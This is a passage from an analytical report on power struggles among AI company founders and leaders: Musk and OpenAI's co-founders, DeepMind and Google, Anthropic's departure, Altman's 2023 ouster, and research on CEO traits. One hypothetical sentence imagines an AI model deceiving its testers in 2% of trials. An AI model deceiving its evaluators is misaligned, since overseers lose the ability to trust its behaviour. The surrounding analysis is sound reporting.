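A month later Altman proposed a governing board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. He thought that whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk agreed to all of it. The plan would have limited the power of any chief executive, but it was also based on the assumption that five wealthy technology founders and investors could decide on the world's behalf.

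Musk feared that DeepMind would win the AI race. In February 2016, when Brockman asked how much to pay new researchers, Musk told him to do whatever it took, because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that a DeepMind win would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he told an aide that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

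The founders gave little reason for this fear in the emails that are public. Altman complained that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and Brockman later claimed that Hassabis had created an industry partnership to draw attention away from OpenAI. Those are ordinary competitive tactics and weak evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule the world. The founders may have known more than they wrote down, and some passages in the emails are blacked out.

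### Billions of dollars and one chief executive

In the summer of 2017, Sutskever told Musk that progress depended mostly on running very large experiments quickly. He wanted to expand from 600 AI chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that the hardware for AGI would eventually cost up to $10 billion. That is about 75 times the $133 million that OpenAI received in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to a court motion by OpenAI (2025).

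The founders began to discuss a for-profit company that could raise money from investors. Brockman reported in July that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right structure at first but might no longer be. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota. Musk called this "the triggering event" and said it was time for the next step.

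Brockman and Sutskever explained their worries about the new company to Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who acted as a go-between. She told Musk that they would accept his having more control if he also spent more time on the company. Their one condition that seemed non-negotiable was an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company would have to be shared after the first two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

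They were also negotiating over shares. Brockman's instinct was to split the equity equally, but Zilis thought Brockman and Sutskever might each settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake. At another point the two men were willing to let Musk own most of the company. They proposed a bare majority for him and 11% each for themselves, according to a Local News Matters report on Brockman's testimony.

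On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

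Adding one director would have ended Musk's majority. But under his plan, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing. The other founders could have blocked new directors too, and later investors would probably have insisted on seats. Musk may well have expected to lose control, but his plan didn't guarantee it.

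Two days later, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) to become the new OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published the registration in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

### The email of September 2017

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They said they had nearly made a final commitment the day before, but had then realised they were hiding serious concerns for fear of losing both men as partners.

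They told Musk they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they believed the negotiation had shown otherwise. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated being a chief executive.

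Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest protection. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. Their leaving would then no longer restrain Musk, and they feared that he would choose to keep control, whatever he currently intended.

They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which both he and they feared Hassabis could create. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. They also worried about plans to buy a chip company through Tesla, which had a duty to make money for its shareholders.

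Sutskever and Brockman then addressed Altman, praising his judgement and crediting him with standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the question. But they could not fully trust him, because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They did not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

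They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pushing on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They asked all four to meet that day.

Musk answered nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with the nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. "Discussions are over," he wrote, and within an hour he added that his earlier offer was no longer on the table. He did not respond to what they had written about control.

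Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but he again did not answer the questions about his motives. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish. She said he was taking ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

### Musk's exit

Musk offered to resume his donations on certain conditions. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified that the other founders would have had to stay for two years, promise not to recruit OpenAI's employees if they left, and let Musk fill two more seats on the nonprofit's board. They did not accept the offer.

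By November, Brockman and Sutskever, who had both objected to Musk's control, were looking for a way to run the company without him. Brockman wrote in his private notes that month that "the true answer is that we want him out", but also that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that Sutskever felt they morally should not kick him out. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) confirms that they privately considered removing Musk from the board, but adds that they did not do it.

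At the end of January 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla's revenue to pay for research. Musk forwarded the suggestion, saying that OpenAI could hope to compete with Google only through Tesla. The others didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

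Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, and Musk said it sounded fine. The draft committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. People who mainly wanted to be in charge would have had little reason to make this promise, but it required little of OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

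In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that would limit investors' returns and answer to the nonprofit's board. Altman became its chief executive and also sat on that board, an arrangement he had advised against in 2015. He took no direct equity, so money does not obviously explain why he wanted the job.

### What the founders said in court

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, both sides agreed that Musk had once sought control of the planned company, but they disagreed about how long he would have kept it and why the talks failed. Musk's account below comes mainly from *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). His co-founders' account comes from Piedmont Exedra, DW and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

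| Question | Musk's account | Altman's and Brockman's account | What Musk wrote or did in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did he want? | A majority stake and four of seven board seats at first | "Absolute control"; Altman said that an early request was for 90% of the equity | Asked for the right to appoint four directors |
| Would his control have ended? | Yes, new shareholders would have diluted it, as at Tesla, where he now owns about 15% | He said so but would not sign a contract to that effect | Wrote that it would "change quickly", under a plan that let his directors block new ones |
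| What did he think of a for-profit OpenAI? | He came to believe that Altman was trying to "steal the charity" | He supported one as long as he controlled it | Had a for-profit company registered |
| Why did he stop donating? | He had lost confidence in his co-founders | To put pressure on them to accept his terms | Wrote that he would not provide free funding for a startup |

Altman testified that a "particularly hair-raising" moment in the negotiations came when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Brockman said he had feared that Musk would hit him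 at a meeting in August 2017, when Musk became so angry that he stormed around the table.

Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Brockman owns a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion, so both had strong reasons to make Musk look bad. Sutskever was not a defendant, and in 2017 he had questioned Altman's motives as well as Musk's. He testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

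Musk's lawyer suggested that Brockman's real motive was money. In August 2017 Brockman had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Brockman explained that a billion dollars would have made the hard work worthwhile. He maintained that the founders could have agreed on equity, but not on Musk's demand for control. His willingness to let Musk own a majority supports this account. But he admitted in a September email that his equity had made him less concerned about control, which suggests that the money mattered too.

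One of Musk's expert witnesses gave evidence for the competitive-pressure explanation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified that the value of AGI creates enormous incentives to be first, and that each company "feels that it needs to be in this race". He agreed that this would apply to Musk if Tesla was also developing AGI.

### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that the time limits were three years for the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for the claim that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves.

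The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). Neither they nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's purpose. Musk announced that he would appeal.

The judge's earlier rulings do not settle this either. When she refused in 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she allowed the case to go to trial, partly because Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he had intended to deceive Musk, but she left it to the trial to decide whether that reading was right (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Even a full verdict would have concerned the founders' promises and duties, and a jury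 could have reached one without deciding which founder most wanted power.

### How the lawsuit shaped the record

The fight produced thousands of pages of internal documents, according to Seetharaman and Stempel, but both sides chose what to emphasise. The messages about Musk's majority stake and his plan for the board come from OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI's 2024 account of the September email quotes the criticism of Musk in its summary, while the doubts about Altman appear only in the full text underneath. There are also small errors. OpenAI's copy gives Altman's reply the same time as Musk's, whereas *OpenAI Email Archives* dates Altman's to the following morning.

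Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. They wrote that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the longer notes that OpenAI later published, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" but is also some kind of for-profit corporation. He wanted OpenAI to keep a charitable purpose, but he was planning to change its structure.

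OpenAI published those notes in January 2026 in response to Musk's filing. Three months earlier, it had blacked out most of its own court motion's account of the 2017 negotiations. Courts often allow such redactions for legitimate reasons, but the timing of the lawsuit still partly determined what outsiders could read.

Brockman's thoughts are also far better documented than anyone else's because he kept a journal. Its entries for six weeks of 2017 filled about a hundred typed pages. He called it a "stream of thought" in which he sometimes contradicted himself. The journal records Brockman wondering how to make a billion dollars, but there is no similar record of Musk's or Altman's private thoughts, so it doesn't show that he cared more about money than they did. Much of the bargaining also took place in meetings and on calls, and often the only evidence of what was said is what the participants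 remembered nine years later.

### Character, bargaining and design

Ordinary bargaining can explain a lot of this. Musk estimated that he had supplied 70% of OpenAI's cash donations, according to what Brockman wrote down in November 2017. People who pay for most of a company usually expect to control it, and co-founders usually want larger shares. The private messages of founders who fell out in other industries would probably show similar suspicions. Nobody has made that comparison, so we can't tell from these emails whether AI founders fight harder for control than other founders do.

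Competitive pressure explains why all four wanted to raise billions, but not why they fell out. If Sutskever and Brockman had cared only about keeping up with Google, they should have accepted Musk's terms and his money. Musk could have kept a large stake in a company that others helped to control, but he left. According to The American Bazaar, Altman also testified that Musk turned down a chance to invest in 2019 because he would no longer back startups he didn't control. Giving up a stake in OpenAI is weaker evidence that Musk cared about control than it would usually be, because he may not have thought he was giving up much. In December 2018 he had put OpenAI's chance of catching up with Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

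The best evidence in these documents that Musk wanted power is his remark about being chief executive. Someone who dislikes the job but wants everyone to know he is in charge seems to value control for its own sake. But the remark comes from his co-founders' account, and Musk may have had another reason. OpenAI says he told them he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to other people. If so, he could have demanded as much control out of confidence in his own judgment as out of a desire for power.

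The evidence about Altman is thinner. His colleagues didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive, but their confusion doesn't show that he wanted power. His objection to Musk's control is hard to interpret because it protected both the principle that nobody should control AGI alone and his own chance of getting the job, which Musk also wanted.

Sutskever and Brockman had identified a design problem that would exist whoever was in charge. A leader can sincerely promise to give up control once AGI is near, but by then he will have far more reason to keep it, and his colleagues will have less power to hold him to his word. A contract with a fixed end date would have helped, provided that somebody could still enforce it. The other founders rejected Musk without finding a lasting solution. The nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman, but when it did so in 2023, he was back within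 five days. The founders' failure to agree on how to share control also helped create another competitor, xAI, which Musk founded that year.

Of the four founders in the dispute, Musk and Altman competed to be chief executive, while Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up personal control. Musk and Altman now each run a frontier AI company. This is what we would expect if the critics were right, but four people is a small sample, and people who want to be chief executive probably get the job more often in every industry. The race had not kept out people who worried about concentrated power, since two of the four raised the problem in writing. Sutskever and Brockman had enough influence to stop Musk from taking control, but neither became OpenAI's chief executive.

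## What later contests for control show: DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI's board

Contests for control of the frontier AI companies continued after Musk left OpenAI in 2018. Google rejected a bid for independence by DeepMind's founders, senior staff left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. If the critics are right, people who wanted power more or were more willing to take risks should have won most of these disputes.

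### DeepMind and its owner

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its large losses for years. DeepMind's founders spent much of that time negotiating for more independence. According to The Verge, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, one idea was to give DeepMind nonprofit status. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis announced this to staff and said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, Fudzilla reported.

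DeepMind's founders lost the contest for control because they had sold legal control to Google in 2014, and a laboratory that loses money cannot easily pay for its own research. Google could have won without an unusually power-hungry leader, since almost any owner would hesitate to give up control of something it had paid for.

DeepMind's founders may have been the more cautious side, because a nonprofit would have been under less pressure to make money from AGI. But independence would also have freed Hassabis from his boss, so a founder who wanted more control could have made the same request. OpenAI's founders had feared in 2017 that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, but four years later he could not persuade his employer to give his laboratory a separate legal structure.

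In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to help influence what was coming.

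Staff disagreed about whether this was a promotion or a demotion. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes engineers who thought DeepMind was losing its independence. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. An important model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California, called Hassabis's new role an expanded one and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

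If Hassabis left by choice, he gave up day-to-day control of a frontier laboratory when he believed AGI was near, which is the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts. If Google pushed him out because its models were late, it was selecting for speed. Even then, his successor, Kavukcuoglu, is an engineer who was appointed to the job, and there is no sign that he fought for it. Kavukcuoglu promised to work with "absolute intention and velocity", but he also wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. Nothing in these reports suggests that he is less careful than Hassabis.

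DeepMind's staff had little power over Google either. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose on classified networks. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after trying for months to change it from inside the company. He is another cautious person who chose to leave an AI company.

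### The split that produced Anthropic

Anthropic's founders describe their departure from OpenAI as a disagreement about safety and trust. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and co-founder, said they were "running towards something", an organisation with safety and responsibility at its centre (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Dario Amodei asked more bluntly why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Although he had led the work on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, he found that the people above him made the main decisions about governance, safety research and releases. He told an interviewer that he had lost faith in the leadership's sincerity (The Decoder).

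Money may also have contributed to the split. In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes a 2021 Financial Times report that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, and found real disagreements about safety. In 2017, for example, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

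Hagey and Jin also describe years of quarrels over rank and credit. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In 2018 he agreed to stay at OpenAI if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Amodei later learned that Altman had told them they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

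In another dispute, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from a senior executive, but when Daniela Amodei called her into the room, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

OpenAI's leaders also had complaints about the Amodeis. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and Altman called this criticism "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point. When Altman promoted Dario Amodei to vice president of research in 2019, he told the board that Dario had agreed not to denigrate other people's projects.

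Sutskever gave further evidence against Amodei in his October 2025 deposition. OpenAI's lawyer read out a passage from a memo Sutskever had written in 2023, which said that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said the memo had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, but he admitted that he did not know precisely what they were. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, so he would have lost some of his authority to a colleague who ran all the research.

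Near the end of 2020, Altman visited Amodei at home to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. An executive could make these demands to gain power, or because he did not trust Altman to tell the board about dangers, so they don't show whether control or safety mattered more to Amodei.

Amodei lost the contest inside OpenAI because Altman held the top job, but he did well after leaving because nearly a dozen colleagues went with him and investors funded a new laboratory. Anthropic announced its first $124 million in May 2021 and has since raised $141 billion, more than a thousand times as much. A similar group leaving OpenAI today would therefore find it far harder to catch up.

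Amodei seems to have been the more cautious contender. Before leaving OpenAI, he wrote that an ideal AI company would be 75% devoted to the public good (safety research and dealing with the dangers and opportunities of AGI) and 25% to the market. His success counts against the idea that caution keeps people from leading frontier companies. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the race selects people who seek control, since he had sought more authority at OpenAI and now runs a company whose founders plan to keep just over half of the shareholder votes.

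He faced competitive pressure at the new company too. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

### The case for dismissing Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that Murati, the chief technology officer, would replace him temporarily. Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, four of the six directors, had signed the decision the day before. Altman and Brockman were the other two. According to Bloomberg Government, former directors later testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

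Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several people left the board for other reasons. The independent directors then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in an email that would disappear after they read it. At the start of the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

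Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences or opinions he described. His claim about Altman's time at Y Combinator relied on Murati's account of what another executive had told her. He testified that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also described some direct experience, saying that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

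Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

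But Murati did not describe a fight between a cautious executive and a reckless one. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field quotes her as saying that her concerns were "completely management related". In a document she apparently shared with Altman in 2022, she complained of "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and wrote that he didn't mind how OpenAI reached $100 million in revenue as long as it got there. These complaints concern speed, but people at ordinary startups make them too.

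Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, and blamed misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial*, 2026). He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and said the directors had given him little explanation (Quartz, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that."

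### How the board lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they kept control of the company for less than a week.

| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16–17 | Four directors dismiss Altman, appoint Murati as interim chief executive and remove Brockman from the board |
| 18–19 | The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic, then choose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati |
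| 20 | More than 750 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, have threatened to leave for Microsoft |
| 22 | Altman is back as chief executive, and most of the directors who dismissed him leave the board |

The merger would have brought a safety-minded rival into OpenAI and, according to The Information, could have put Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever recalled a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very soon after they began. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. Sutskever confirmed the talks at the trial in May 2026, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec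 Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Amodei's interest fits both competing explanations for his departure from OpenAI. Someone who wanted control would welcome the chance to run both companies, and so would someone who thought OpenAI would be safer in his hands. A merger would also have removed one competitor from the race, a step that Armstrong and colleagues' model supports.

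The staff revolt decided the outcome. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, so they could threaten to resign without risking their careers. If they had left, the directors would have kept the nonprofit and its legal rights but had very few people to build anything. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He changed sides because he thought that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to testimony quoted by CTech.

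OpenAI's employees succeeded where Google's had failed. The 750 who signed at OpenAI were almost the whole company and had another employer ready to hire them together, whereas the 580 who signed at Google were a tiny part of its staff and were asking it to reconsider one contract. Staff loyalty can therefore protect the head of a young AI company far better than it can protect the head of a division inside a large one.

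Competition among AI companies made the threat more effective. During the crisis, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon". A company in a long leadership dispute may lose its staff to rivals before anyone wins, so everyone has a reason to settle quickly. This favours whoever can restore order soonest. At OpenAI that was Altman, but at another company it might be a cautious leader whom the staff trusted.

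Murati could have made the board's decision more acceptable to staff. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had furthered the directors' own concerns, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team this. By Toner's account, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her support would help it do that. Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter.

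Altman texted Murati that weekend that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", so his messages do not show that he was determined to get his job back whatever the consequences. But he and Nadella had also rejected a board that D'Angelo was trying to arrange. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, reported that Musk's lawyer later questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, including a new board. Few chief executives would return to work for the directors who had just fired them, so these conditions are not strong evidence of an unusual desire for power.

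The directors took a large risk too. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. She was apparently willing to risk the company to avoid a worse outcome for humanity. Whether the bolder side won in 2023 therefore depends on which risk is meant, since Toner took the greater risk with the company itself.

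Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. More experienced directors might have spoken to more witnesses, secured Murati's support and explained themselves to employees before Microsoft made its offer. Altman was much better than the directors at winning and keeping allies. That fits Sutskever's view that the person in charge of AGI will be good at power, but it doesn't show that Altman wanted power more than the four directors who tried to take it from him. Sutskever had once supported removing Toner from the board after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic.

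OpenAI's board gave the job to a more cautious leader, Shear, who had publicly argued for slowing AI development. He could not keep it because the employees wanted Altman.

A later review supported parts of both sides' accounts. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The full report is not public, and OpenAI had already reinstated Altman when it published the summary. Asked about the investigation's integrity, Sutskever said he had been too removed from it to judge.

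### Leaders who did not win a fight

Three contests are too few to establish a pattern. Even if the person who wanted power more had clearly won all three, that would happen one time in eight if each contest were a coin toss. Disputes also seldom become public when they end quietly, with a founder accepting limits on his power or a board replacing a leader without a revolt.

The appointed leaders are the clearest exceptions to the critics' account. Pichai didn't found Google or fight DeepMind's founders for a company of his own, but his job gives him authority over one of the leading AI laboratories. Kavukcuoglu now runs that laboratory because Pichai chose him. Both may want power, but neither needed a founder's confidence that only he could be trusted to build AGI.

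Murati is a more ambiguous case. She held the top job at OpenAI for about two days and did little to keep it. She left in September 2024, along with two other senior executives (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). But she now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so her departure doesn't show that she didn't want to lead. Sutskever also resigned, in May 2024, and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the same year. He said his new vision was better suited to a new company.

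Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He said Discovery Loop might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests. Google will invest in it and sell it computing power, so Dean will still partly depend on Google.

Anthropic is the only one of these new companies that has reached the frontier. Its founders left when the field was much smaller, while the others have to compete with companies that can spend many billions of dollars. People who disagree with a frontier company's leadership can still leave and start a company, but few will lead a rival of the same size.

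## How far a leader's traits change what a company does

If almost anyone running OpenAI would make the same decisions as Altman, it hardly matters whether the race selected him for his character. Many management theorists used to think that a company's choice of leader made little difference to its decisions, because large organisations change slowly and markets leave them few choices. In 1984 the management researchers Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that a company's decisions partly reflect the experience, values and personality of its senior managers. The theory, as Bekos and Chari (2026) explain in *Upper Echelons Theory*, is that executives face far more information than they can absorb, so they look at only some of it, take in only part of what they look at, and interpret that part in light of what they already believe.

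Suppose a safety team reports that a new AI model deceived its testers in 2% of trials. One chief executive might see a rare fault to fix after release, while another might see proof that the company doesn't understand its own model. The report isn't enough to determine who is right, so the decision whether to release the model depends on who is chief executive.

Pressure can make a leader's character matter more. Bekos and Chari describe research suggesting that overworked executives rely more on mental shortcuts, past experience and their own dispositions. A race therefore reduces the influence of a leader's character by removing some options, as the competitive-pressure explanation says, but can also increase it by leaving less time to think carefully about the rest.

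### How much of a company's performance depends on its chief executive

Researchers have tried to measure the influence of chief executives by estimating how much of the variation in company results over many years comes from the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. Estimates of the chief executive's share are most often near 15%, according to Quigley and Graffin (2017). If that is right, a chief executive one standard deviation better than average improves the company's results by about 0.39 standard deviations.

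Luck can inflate this figure. If profits were pure chance and every chief executive served for five years, some would still average higher profits than others, and a simple calculation would credit chief executives with about 20% of the yearly variation.

Markus Fitza tested for this by simulating companies whose results depended only on chance, then analysing them in the same way as real ones. Carrier Management (2015) reported his finding that chance could account for more than 70% of the effect measured in earlier studies. Taking 70% off the usual estimate leaves about 4.5% of the variation, and an improvement of 0.21 standard deviations instead of 0.39. Quigley and Graffin replied that better statistical methods avoid the problem. Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that they don't under more realistic assumptions about how luck works.

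The effect also seems to vary with time and circumstances. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) analysed more than 18,000 company-years across 60 years and 30 industries, and found that the effect had grown considerably. A much older study by Lieberson and O'Connor found that the quality of management mattered more in new or recently merged organisations than in established ones.

These results are only a rough guide to AI companies, because they concern financial performance. Two AI companies could earn the same profits while one took ten times the risk of a catastrophe. A leader could therefore affect safety a great deal while barely affecting profits. Studies that link particular traits to particular decisions are more useful.

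### Narcissism, overconfidence and bold decisions

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Those who scored higher on their index of narcissism changed strategy more and bought more and larger companies. Their companies' results were also more extreme and fluctuated more, but on average were generally no better or worse than those of other companies.

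This pattern gave bold leaders an advantage in the earlier example of 100 leaders competing to clear a bar. The computer industry also resembles frontier AI more than most industries do. But the study covered leaders already in office, so it doesn't show that narcissism helped any of them get the job.

Later research suggests that narcissism has mixed effects. *The double‐edged sword of CEO narcissism* (Kraft, 2022) combined 68 studies and found that narcissistic chief executives can improve performance by encouraging innovation, but their other actions tend to cancel out the benefit. When chief executives had more freedom to act, both the benefits and the harms grew, but the harms grew more, so narcissism lowered performance overall.

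*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues, 2022) combined 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because those executives took more strategic risks. The link was generally stronger where chief executives had more freedom. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) also found a positive link, which was stronger in countries whose cultures value assertiveness and tolerate uncertainty.

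If these results apply to AI, investors have a reason to back overconfident founders, which supports part of the critics' argument. We can't tell from these results whether overconfidence is good for anyone other than investors, because a company's financial results leave out most of the harm it does to outsiders.

Success can also make executives bolder. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) argued that executives treat recent success and praise as evidence of their own ability, even when they came from luck or good publicity, and then see less risk in their next decision. According to Singapore Management University, Korcan Kavusan and colleagues found that highly narcissistic chief executives made more acquisitions when their companies were beating their targets, while those low in narcissism avoided acquisitions at such times.

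This suggests a way to distinguish character from competitive pressure. Pressure should produce the most risk-taking in companies that are behind, as it seemed to do among the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Pressure is a weaker explanation if a leader takes more risks when his company is comfortably ahead. By this test, SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor isn't evidence of character, because Musk reportedly thought that xAI had fallen behind.

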